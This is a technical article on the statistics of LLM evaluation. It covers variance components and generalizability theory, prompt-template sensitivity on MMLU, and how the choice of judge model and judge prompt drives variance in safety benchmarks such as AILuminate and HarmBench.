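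Those three prompts have the highest averages, between 3.81 and 3.89, while the other seven lie between 3.46 and 3.63. When the mean-squares calculation includes only the baseline and the four minor variations, the prompt share falls from 36% to about 10% and the interaction from 13% to about 6%. The 36% figure therefore mostly measures how far instructions can steer a model towards originality. Accidental differences in wording should have a smaller effect here.

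Wording alone may account for less than 10% of the variance, because two of the five variations also change what the prompt asks for. The phrasing variation asks for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas", and the variation that reorders the information asks for inventive and surprising purposes. These two scored highest of the five. Typing errors, which don't change the request, left the average unchanged at 3.49.

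In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) varied the intent of a request, meaning what the user wants to know, separately from its wording. They wrote 24 estimation tasks with 12 intents each. Changing the income in a tax question, for instance, changes the intent. They also made ten paraphrases of each task by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English, and filtered out those that had changed the meaning. This let them estimate how much of the variance in a model's answers came from intent, from wording and from everything else. Intent explained about half of the variance in the three larger models they tested and about a fifth in the two smaller ones. An evaluation that always changes intent and wording together can't separate their effects afterwards.

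### Projecting the error of a new design

Variance components are useful mainly because they let an evaluator estimate the precision of a test before running it. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does this for educational tests. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory divides the error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions.

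In a generalizability study, or G study, the researcher estimates the variance components from a crossed design. In a decision study, or D study, the researcher then puts different numbers of items or raters into the error formula, which requires no new data. Haase and colleagues' experiment can serve as the G study, with the models as the things measured and the prompts and rollouts as sources of error.

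The published cells imply a total variance of about 0.080, so the interaction's 12.07% is 0.0097 and the noise's 10.56% is 0.0085. For two models that each answer P shared prompts R times, the variance of the gap is then

2 × 0.0097/P + 2 × 0.0085/(P × R)

If the models answer separate prompts, the prompt component of 0.029 adds 2 × 0.029/P.

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Standard error of the gap, shared prompts | Standard error of the gap, separate prompts |
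|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

Increasing from one prompt with one reply to ten prompts with 100 replies each cuts the standard error from 0.19 to 0.044 on the five-point scale. Nearly all of that gain comes from adding prompts, since ten prompts with one reply each already reduce the error to 0.060.

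The theory calls the error in a comparison on shared conditions relative error. Absolute error also includes the prompt effect, and it matters when the evaluator wants to compare a model with a fixed standard, such as a maximum acceptable rate of deception. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) describes a reliability coefficient for each. The generalizability coefficient is

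model variance / (model variance + relative error variance)

The coefficient based on relative error is 0.64 for one prompt with one reply and 0.97 for ten prompts with 100 replies each. With a single prompt, it cannot exceed 0.77 no matter how many replies the evaluator collects. The coefficient based on absolute error is lower, at 0.41 and 0.89 for the same two designs.

These coefficients are less helpful than the standard error for comparing close variants. They depend on how much the tested models differ from one another, so adding a very weak model would raise them without making the estimated gap between any other two models more precise. Anand reports the smallest detectable gap as the main result because the variance between systems is so poorly estimated, which is a related problem.

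### Why the shares do not carry over to two variants

Differences between models made up 40.94% of the variance in this group of twelve models from eight developers. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, whose average originality of 4.06 is far above the rest, would cut the model variance by more than half. Anand saw a similar effect on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored by a judge. Differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance across 42 systems from 2024 to 2026, and 2.8% across current frontier models alone.

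The choice of prompts matters just as much. In Haase and colleagues' data, the variance between models was three times as large under the persona prompt as under the baseline. But *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which also compared prompting strategies across models, found that the prompt and its interactions contributed little variance relative to other sources.

Each reply's originality score averages the scores of about 48 ideas, which keeps rollout noise low. A test that records a single yes or no per reply would have much more rollout noise. One automated scorer rated every idea, so any bias it has toward a particular model's style counts as part of the model effect.

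The twelve models include two closely related pairs: GPT 5.1 and its successor GPT 5.2, and Qwen 3 235B with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). The published averages allow a paired comparison of the two models in each pair.

| | GPT 5.1 minus GPT 5.2 | Qwen thinking minus ordinary Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.164 | 0.119 |
| SD of the gap across ten prompts | 0.143 | 0.054 |
| Standard error, 100 replies per prompt | 0.045 | 0.017 |
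| 95% interval | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Projected standard error, one reply per prompt | 0.053 | 0.055 |

For the Qwen pair alone, the mean-squares calculation attributes about 14% of the variance to the model and 53% to the prompt. Despite the model's smaller share, the thinking version scored higher on all ten prompts, and the gap is seven standard errors. Even a modest gap shows up clearly here because the interaction between model and prompt accounts for only about 3% of the variance.

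The gap between the two GPT releases varied across prompts about as much as the gap between any two of the twelve models. GPT 5.1 led by 0.47 on the persona prompt, but GPT 5.2 led by 0.08 on the prompt that banned titles and colons. With 100 replies per model, the 0.08 lead is about ten standard errors of rollout noise, so an evaluator who had used only this prompt would have been very confident in the wrong ranking.

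The pairs also call for different designs. Going from one reply per prompt to 100 cuts the standard error by about 70% for Qwen but by only 15% for GPT, where new prompts would help more. The pooled figures for twelve models describe the GPT pair well but would mislead anyone planning a test of the Qwen pair. A small pilot on the two variants being compared, with several replies per prompt, is safer. Messing likewise recommends a pilot across the conditions that vary in actual use, and treats the result as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule because the result depends on the prompts and judges chosen.

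### Two million answers to personality questions

A much larger study shows what researchers miss when they measure only the spread within each model. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers to personality questionnaires, mostly from open models. The questionnaires cover the Big Five traits and three darker ones, such as narcissism, and the model rates each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the statements into 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement.

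Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. Most of the tests ran at temperature 0, which removes most rollout noise, so the spread comes largely from the order of the questions. The model's earlier answers stayed in its context, so changing the order also changed the conversation it was continuing.

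Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the basis for consistent behaviour. Whether two models differ is a separate question. If each model has an SD of 0.3 on a question and answers it once, in its own random order, the difference between their answers has a standard error of about 0.42. Averaging over 250 orders per model reduces the standard error to 0.027, which would make a difference of 0.1 easy to detect. Giving both models the same 250 orders could reduce it further, but we can't calculate by how much from the SD alone.

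The study also tested whether keeping the earlier conversation in view affects how consistent models are. It reports that doing so made answers more consistent for the four models with at least 50 billion parameters (p < 0.001, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). Because this test uses only the direction and rank order of the differences, its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.125 with four pairs of values. The analysis must therefore have compared more units than the four models, presumably the 71 questions each one answered. The p-value is evidence about these four models, and much weaker evidence about large models in general.

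## MMLU under many prompt templates: which wordings to sample

Haase and colleagues' creativity prompts mixed accidental rewordings with requests for more originality. A test with an answer key makes the two easier to separate, because a mere rewording shouldn't change the right answer. Researchers have studied the effect of rewording most on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of world knowledge with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, each with one correct answer out of four.

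A prompt template is the text around a question that introduces it, labels the options and gives the reply instructions. One template might label the options "A)" to "D)" and another "[A]" to "[D]". Applying one template to all of MMLU produces one prompt variant of every item. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) kept the letters in place and shuffled the answers beside them.

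### How far templates move scores

Early studies found that changing the prompt template had very large effects. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and saw accuracy differ by up to 76 percentage points on tasks from the SuperNaturalInstructions collection. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) paraphrased the instructions and found that model rankings under different paraphrases often correlated only weakly or moderately, so they recommended comparing models on a summary such as the average over many templates.

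MMLU scores are steadier than this when averaged over the whole test. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. Each model's overall accuracy varied fairly little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored highest under every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst templates averaged about 10 points for most models.

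Much of that 10-point spread could come from individual answers that flip when the template changes. Suppose any two templates produce different verdicts on a random 10% of questions. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so the best of 100 templates would beat the worst by about 7 points even if no template were better in general. The same flip rate would produce a spread of about 1 point over all 14,000 questions and about 25 points in a behavioural test with 20 scenarios.

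More capable models still react to wording. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU and two other benchmarks. The models' ranges of scores often overlapped, and the researchers warn that someone could pick a wording to support a preferred ranking. (On shared wordings, overlap alone doesn't make a ranking uncertain.)

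*Brittlebench* covers two 2025 models whose developers have since released newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and stayed within 0.4 points of that under three kinds of paraphrase. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, fell from 74.0% to between 68.3% and 69.4% under the same kinds of paraphrase. Typing errors lowered Claude's average by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3.

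### What counts as the same question

An evaluator first has to define the population of wordings to sample from. Lior and colleagues define it as all changes to a dataset's prompts that preserve their meaning, including paraphrased instructions, different option labels and extra spaces. Nobody can list all these changes, so in practice the population is whatever a generator can produce. For multiple-choice tests, they recommend the framework behind DOVE, a large dataset that Eliya Habba and colleagues built for studying prompt sensitivity.

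They also treat every wording as equally likely, which rarely matches real use. If 90 templates in a list differ only in their separators and 10 rephrase the instruction, the average mostly reflects how the model scores with different separators.

Messing sets stricter limits, requiring prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is therefore a separate factor in the design rather than a rewording.

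*Brittlebench* uses a looser criterion, requiring only that the correct answer stay the same and that the prompt still contain the information needed to reach it. An AI judge checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of alteration and found only five failures. Some came from splitting or deleting words essential to the logic, such as "greater than". But the criterion admits prompts that few people would write. For example, at the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for typing errors.

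Both definitions are reasonable, though a result for one population may not hold for the other. Behavioural tests have the further problem that there is no answer key to show when a rewording has changed the meaning. Someone rewording the insider-trading scenario would have to list the facts that bear on the decision and keep them fixed.

### Four ways to choose variants

An evaluator who samples templates at random from a defined list can calculate a standard error and generalise to the rest of the list, but no further. Polo and colleagues built their MMLU templates by repeatedly swapping separators, spacing and similar features, so their results generalise to other formats of that kind but provide little evidence about paraphrases.

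Results from hand-picked templates hold only for those templates, and are misleading when a developer tries many and reports the best. Polo and colleagues suggest treating the 95th percentile of accuracy across templates as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance and the 5th percentile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get.

Model-written paraphrases are easy to produce, but they reflect the style of the model that wrote them. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o's paraphrases barely affected most models and raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The paper suggests that such paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language, and that models may do better on model-written text. A set made only of these paraphrases would leave out the hurried, misspelled requests that real users send.

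Adversarial variants come from searching for wordings that make the model fail. On MMLU, some pairs of alterations cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either alteration did alone. Adversarial variants can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The worst result found can only get worse as the search continues, so a comparison of two models' worst cases is fair only if the search effort is the same for both.

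The choice of prompt variants can even reverse the ranking of two related models. The table compares Llama 3.3 70B with its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, using the average accuracies *Brittlebench* reports across its six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Number of changes | Llama 3.3 minus Llama 3.1, in points | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Typos, split words and other damage to the text | 6 | +1.1 to +2.0 | +1.7 |
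| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 3 | +4.9 to +10.2 | +6.9 |
| Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 3 | −2.3 to +6.0 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o paraphrases | 3 | −1.5 to −1.0 | −1.2 |

Llama 3.3's accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 66.5% when the text was damaged, but its lead over Llama 3.1 hardly changed because the damage lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount. Padding lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy much more than Llama 3.3's. An evaluator would find a large improvement from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 if they sampled only padding, but a slight decline if they sampled only paraphrases.

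The published averages don't include standard errors for these gaps, so a lead of about 1 point may be noise. The difference between −1.2 and +6.9 is much harder to dismiss as noise. The average over all 15 changes is +2.2, but it gives damaged text twice the weight of paraphrases only because the benchmark includes twice as many kinds of damage. Reporting the gap for each kind of change is more informative. If a single number is necessary, it is better to weight the kinds by how often users are likely to produce them.

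### Estimating 100 templates from a few calls

Running 100 templates on every MMLU question would take 1.4 million calls per model. PromptEval, a method developed by Polo and colleagues, uses a small fraction of those calls to estimate how accuracy is distributed across the templates.

It begins by spreading the calls evenly, so that each template gets about the same number of questions and each question appears under about the same number of templates. It then fits a formula from educational testing to the right and wrong answers:

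probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ measures how well the model does with a given template, and β measures how hard a given question is. Because question difficulties are the same across templates, answers collected under one template help predict those under another. For each template, the method keeps the observed answers, fills in the missing ones with predicted probabilities and averages them all. The resulting 100 estimates give the median, the 5th percentile or any other quantile of the distribution.

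Suppose a subject has 250 questions and the evaluator can make 500 calls, enough to run two templates in full. Spread across 100 templates, that is only five questions each. If the model answers four of the five correctly under one template, its raw accuracy is 80%, which is very noisy. If the formula predicts an average of 68% on the other 245 questions, the estimate becomes (4 + 0.68 × 245)/250, or 68.2%.

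More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that results from one template help estimate scores on similar ones. In tests on MMLU and two other benchmarks, the method usually estimated the median well from 200 calls per task, about 1% of the full number, but needed more calls to estimate the extremes. Polo and colleagues estimate that recovering the whole distribution takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary single-template evaluations.

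The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question. A template that confused the model only on long questions would break this assumption. The basic method also needs right-or-wrong scores, so a flattery rating from 0 to 100 would require a cut-off or a different formula. PromptEval does not decide which templates belong in the list, a limitation its developers acknowledge.

An evaluator who only wants the average gap between two variants doesn't need the formula. She can randomly pair templates with questions, give the same pairs to both models and average the differences in score. PromptEval is more useful for questions about the tails, such as whether a new release does worse than the old one under the least favourable 5% of templates.

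### How many wordings are enough

ReliableEval is a procedure for choosing how many wordings to sample. The evaluator first sets a tolerance for error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, for which Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) and 10%. She then runs a cheap reference model on many wordings (100 in their experiments) and treats its average accuracy over all of them as the true value. Next, she draws many subsets of each size and records how far each subset's average is from that value. She uses the smallest size at which the 95th percentile of these errors is within the tolerance.

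Under a normal approximation, if accuracy varies across wordings with an SD of 2 points, about 16 wordings keep the error within 1 point 95% of the time. With an SD of 5 points, it takes 97. The procedure would give only about 50 for the same SD, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 wordings that define the true value. As a subset grows, it covers more of that set, so its error shrinks faster than it would for a sample from a much larger population. An evaluator who gets a number close to half the reference set should therefore enlarge the set.

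Lior and colleagues apply the same tolerance of 0.01 to the variance across wordings, where it has almost no effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, an SD of 5 percentage points is a variance of 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of the true value. Anyone who wants to estimate the spread as well as the average would need a separate tolerance for it.

The required number of wordings differed between benchmarks and between models. Llama 3.1 8B needed more than Llama 3.3 70B, so the smaller model could serve as a conservative reference that takes less compute. But the procedure controls the error in one model's average, while a comparison depends on the error in the gap between two models. To control that error, the evaluator can run both variants on the reference set and apply the same resampling to their paired differences. For the two Llama models, six kinds of text damage would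 be plenty, since the gap's SD across them was only 0.35 points, compared with 2.9 points across the three kinds of padding.

### Why one study finds 2.7% and another finds half

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters on MMLU. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompts, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four variants. *Brittlebench* attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to meaning-preserving changes, with the models pooled. By model, the share is about half for most open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

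The studies break down the variance of different quantities. *Brittlebench* breaks down the variance of one model's individual answers, each scored 0 or 1. Part of that variance comes from questions the model tends to get right or wrong under every wording, and the rest comes from answers that change between wordings. Messing breaks down the variance of an average over 200 questions and all four variants. Changes in individual answers mostly cancel out in that average, as they do in Polo and colleagues' whole-test scores.

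Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, so a single answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose also that half of this variance comes from stable differences in difficulty between questions, and half from flips between right and wrong that are specific to a question and a wording. Averaging over 200 questions with four wordings each divides the difficulty variance by 200 and the flip variance by 800.

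| Quantity | Variance from difficulty | Variance from wording | Share from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Average of 200 questions under 4 wordings | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 20% |
| The same, plus a fifth wording that scores 15 points lower | 0.0004 | 0.00098 | 71% |

Averaging alone lowers the share from 50% to 20%, which is still above 2.7%. Working backwards, 2.7% of the variance of such an average corresponds to roughly 10% of the variance of single answers. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of variants. Messing's four wordings kept the answer format fixed, while the *Brittlebench* set includes heavy typos, deleted words and rows of quotation marks. *Brittlebench* notes that a more aggressive set would automatically raise the share. The *Brittlebench* figure also includes any rollout noise, which Messing was able to separate by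 making eight calls per cell.

Something like the last row of the table happened in Messing's study. A fifth variant omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were too long and got cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. A drop that affects the whole test doesn't cancel out across questions, and adding questions would only increase its share.

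Messing excluded the variant because it broke the rule about answer format. That seems right for a test of knowledge, since a cut-off reply doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. An evaluator studying how models respond to vague requests might want to keep it, but would have to let the replies finish.

Neither percentage is enough to tell whether two models differ. *Brittlebench* calculates its share separately for each model, so the share can't distinguish wordings that lower every model's score equally from those that mainly lower one model's. Its rankings are more relevant. A single alteration to the prompt changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, and padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed it most.

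### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

A correct reply can still fail the scoring rule, and Messing's fifth variant is an extreme case of this. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, though not on MMLU, with 12 templates for each. They scored the models both with the usual automatic rules and with an AI judge that compared each reply with the correct answer.

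For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this rule put Gemma-2's accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with an SD of 28 points. With the judge, the SD was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small an SD and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

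Rankings also became steadier. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the MATH benchmark, where the automatic rule already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, so a flexible rule can work as well as a judge.

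The choice of templates explains part of the result. Four of the 12 number the options instead of lettering them, and several prescribe different sentences for the reply, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". Under Messing's rule these would count as changes of answer format, which are the changes rigid scoring is most likely to fail on.

Many individual verdicts can change between templates even when average scores are stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. They also report Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement. 1 − κ is the share of the variance of single answers that lies within questions, so it can be compared with the *Brittlebench* figure. It is about 19% overall and 33% on GPQA Diamond. Wording still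 matters when people do the scoring, though less than the *Brittlebench* figures for open models suggest.

*Brittlebench* may include some scoring failures, because it accepts only answers that appear inside a special tag. When the prompt contained worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score 20% or more on most of these tests, so many replies probably lacked a readable answer. The same problem could explain part of Llama 3.3's lead over Llama 3.1 under padding.

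The objection applies to behavioural tests that rely on fixed phrases. A refusal test that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss "I'd rather not". If fine-tuning changed only how a model phrases its refusals, the test could wrongly show a change in behaviour. Pairing doesn't remove this error, because the error affects one variant more than the other. An evaluator can check for it by counting the unreadable replies for each model and wording, and by having people read a sample of the rest.

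Scoring error is a much less convincing explanation of the insider-trading results. A model either makes the trade or doesn't, and a scoring rule would have to misread trades far more often under some company names than under others to produce the swings in Llama-3.3-70B's rate. Hua and colleagues' judge also had an easier task than most judges in behavioural tests, because it could compare each reply with a correct answer. A judge that rates flattery or deception has no correct answer to use, so replacing a rigid rule with a judge may only replace one source of error with another.

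## Safety ratings in AILuminate: when the judge is the largest source of variance

A safety judge has no answer key, so a safety score depends partly on the evaluator's choice of judge and instructions. In a single-author preprint, Messing measured this dependence on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe replies in 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Messing lists affiliations with New York University and MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate.

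Four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered 36 of the benchmark's public requests. Messing dropped three replies, leaving 141. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated every remaining reply as safe or unsafe, eight times under each of five judge prompts. About 94% of the ratings were "safe". Most of the variance came from borderline replies, where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

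### Which variance the shares divide

In this analysis, an item is one model's reply to one request, and "prompt" means the instructions to the judge. The wording of those instructions explains under 0.5% of the variance, but this is no evidence of how the four models would react to reworded requests.

As in the MMLU analysis, the shares are fractions of the variance of an average, here the average over all replies, judge prompts, judges and repeats. Averaging has already divided each source's variance by the number of separate values that source contributes.

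| Source | Values averaged | Published share | Approximate share with one judge and one judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | 43.8% | 34% |
| Reply, within a hazard category | 141 | 20.8% | 5% |
| Reply-by-judge interaction | 423 | 16.7% | 13% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 15 | 12.4% | 48% |
| Judge prompt | 5 | under 0.5% | under 1% |

The last column undoes some of the averaging. With one judge instead of three, the judge variance is three times as large, and with one judge and one prompt instead of 15 combinations, the prompt-by-judge variance is 15 times as large. (The column ignores a few smaller sources.)

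The wording of the judges' instructions appears to have little effect in the published shares of variance because a wording that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient, and these effects mostly cancel across the panel. With a single judge, they can't cancel, and wording may then be the largest source of error.

In a single rating, the reply-by-judge variance is about 54 times the judge variance. It makes up a smaller share of the variance in an average over 141 replies because disagreements about particular replies largely cancel out, while a judge's general strictness affects every reply.

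### What extra judges buy

Messing used the components to project the standard error of 360 possible designs, as generalizability theory allows. Compared with one judge, one judge prompt and one rating per reply, using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine ratings per reply. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 ratings per reply.

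Most of the 49% comes from the extra judges. By the same formula, adding two judges and no prompts would cut the standard error by about 39% at three times the cost, while adding two prompts and no judges would cut it by about 17%. Doubling the number of replies would cut it by about 5%, and no number of replies could cut it by more than about 10%. At a fixed budget, designs that use fewer replies and more judges cut the standard error by only 9%.

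Three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ. A variance estimated from three values has two degrees of freedom, so if the three were a random sample, the true variance could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it. Messing dropped each judge in turn to check that no single one drives the result. The three judge-related terms make up 73% of the variance with the full panel and between 68% and 83% with one judge removed, but this doesn't show how a fourth judge would change the result.

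The starting point also differs from how MLCommons grades models. Version 1.0 of AILuminate used a fixed ensemble of evaluator models, and since version 1.2 the benchmark has used one evaluator that MLCommons trained. The shares describe three general-purpose judges, so they don't measure the error in AILuminate's official grades.

### A strict judge and a partial one

These projections are for the average rating. Much of the judge variance cancels when the same judges rate two models and we compare the results. If a judge wrongly marks an extra 4% of replies as unsafe for both models, the difference between them stays the same, but if it does so only for the model whose refusals are curt, the difference is wrong by 4 percentage points. As with shared prompts, when J judges each rate both models, the variance they add to the difference is twice the model-by-judge interaction variance divided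 by J.

Messing does not estimate the judge-by-model interaction and lists it among the limitations. In the AILuminate data it would be part of the reply-by-judge term, because each reply belongs to one model. The formula shrinks that term as the number of replies grows, which assumes that the disagreements are independent. But a judge biased towards Grok's style would favour all 35 or so of Grok's replies, and adding more of them wouldn't remove the bias.

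*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that allow an estimate. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the two models with the highest averages.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash's score | GPT-5.2's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
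| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

As a judge, Gemini gave both models about 1.8 points more than Qwen did, but the gap between the models was nearly the same with either judge. The exception was GPT-5.2, which favoured its own answers. Gemini's answers lead by 0.03 points across all five judges and by 0.16 across the three that aren't contestants in this comparison.

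Zhu and colleagues attribute over 94% of the variance in a model's score to the judge when one judge rates one answer per question. This figure also applies to a single model's score, not to the gap between two models. For the three strongest models (these two and Claude Sonnet 4.6), the mean-squares method gives a judge SD of about 0.68 points and a model-by-judge SD of about 0.2, part of which is sampling noise. If a different judge rated each model, the choice of judges would add a standard error of about 1.0 point to the gap between two models. Using the same judge for both models reduces that to 0.29, and using the same five judges reduces it to 0.13. The three models' averages lie within 0.14 points of one another, so a single judge can't rank them reliably.

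A model-by-judge interaction can also arise without favouritism, because a judge that can't tell good answers from poor ones shrinks real differences between models. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them between 5.99 and 8.68.

Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each rates an equal share of the answers and the total number of ratings stays the same. With five ratings per question, a single judge's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples, and rotation lowered this to 20%. An evaluator comparing two variants should also give both variants' replies to an item to the same judge, so that the judge's strictness cancels out of the comparison.

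The small pilot that Messing recommends needs at least 30 items, three judge prompts, two judges and three repeats, for a total of 540 ratings. To measure the model-by-judge interaction, the pilot also needs replies from both variants to the same requests, and the evaluator should calculate the gap separately for each judge.

### Twelve instructions for one judge

The AILuminate components imply that the wording of the judge prompt matters a good deal when there is only one judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested this on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful content. Six models answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply under 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the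 judge. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of these four combinations.

DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt. Across the six models, the range averaged 13.4 percentage points. Rates also differed widely between wordings of the same kind of prompt, with an average range of 10.8 points for the most sensitive kind.

The ranking was much steadier than the rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 judge prompts, between 5.0 and 15.3 points above GLM-5's. Zhang measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and found an average of 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so switching from one judge prompt to another reversed the order of fewer than one pair on average.

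The disagreements were mostly about models in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in 84% of bootstrap resamples, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. These rates overstate the risk of a reversal from any one choice of prompt, because a resample counts as a reversal if even two of the 12 prompts disagree about the order. Zhang describes MiniMax M2 as reliably the safest model, although it changed places with GPT-4.1 in 52% of resamples.

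The published rates help explain the 84%. Across the 12 judge prompts, the rates for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each have an SD of about 6 points, while the gap between them has an SD of 2.4 points. GLM-5 had the higher rate under all six claim-by-claim prompts, by 3.8 points on average, but the average gap was almost exactly zero under the six prompts for an overall verdict. An evaluator should report those two results separately, since the combined average of 1.9 points describes neither way of judging. With only 400 requests, the choice of requests alone could give the gap a standard error of up to about 2.5 points.

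Much of the sensitivity comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. The share of replies to them judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across judge prompts, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether some of these replies, such as a paraphrase of a copyrighted text, are harmful. For copyright requests, a more exact definition of harm would help more than averaging over different wordings of the judge prompt.

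A supplementary test with three judge models produced less stable rankings (average τ of 0.74), but it can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. GLM-5 gave the highest harmful rates of the three judges, but it also received the third wording of every prompt. Those wordings had also produced the highest average rates under Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The "Prompt Lottery"

Subasic, Levert and colleagues at the freelancing platform Upwork ran a broader test with five judge models in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They took judge prompts for tasks such as rating dialogue, summaries and factual answers, and wrote four paraphrases of each. Human readers largely agreed that the paraphrases described the same evaluation.

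When a judge rated the same answers five times with an unchanged prompt at a temperature near zero, Fleiss' κ was 0.89. With reworded prompts it fell sharply, to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to averages between 0.34 and 0.47 for the five judges according to its results table. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the researchers say they normalised the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they rescaled a measure that normally runs from −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary κ of 0.60, and the gap between humans and judges is smaller than it looks.

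A low κ doesn't necessarily mean the ranking of models is unstable, because κ also falls when a new wording makes the judge equally stricter with every model. Subasic and colleagues therefore ranked four models under each of the five wordings, with 100 answers per task. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed (τ = 1.00). On factual questions from SQuAD v2, τ was 0.18, and GPT-4o's rank varied from first to third.

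This is surprising, because the judges were more consistent in rating factual correctness than in rating open-ended dialogue. A likely explanation is that the four models were nearly tied on the factual questions. If two models differ by one correct answer out of 100, a couple of changed verdicts can reverse their ranking. The number of reversals depends on how close the models' scores are as well as on how consistent the judge is, so it is hard to compare between tasks.

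When the researchers combined the five wordings, the ratings correlated best with human ratings if they kept only the cases where more than half of the wordings agreed. On one dataset the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a plain average. But on rating scales this rule leaves about 41% of cases without a rating. When the researchers filled those gaps with the average, this method did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. The benefit may therefore come mainly from skipping hard cases. Skipping them is risky in a comparison, because one variant may produce more disputed replies than the other.

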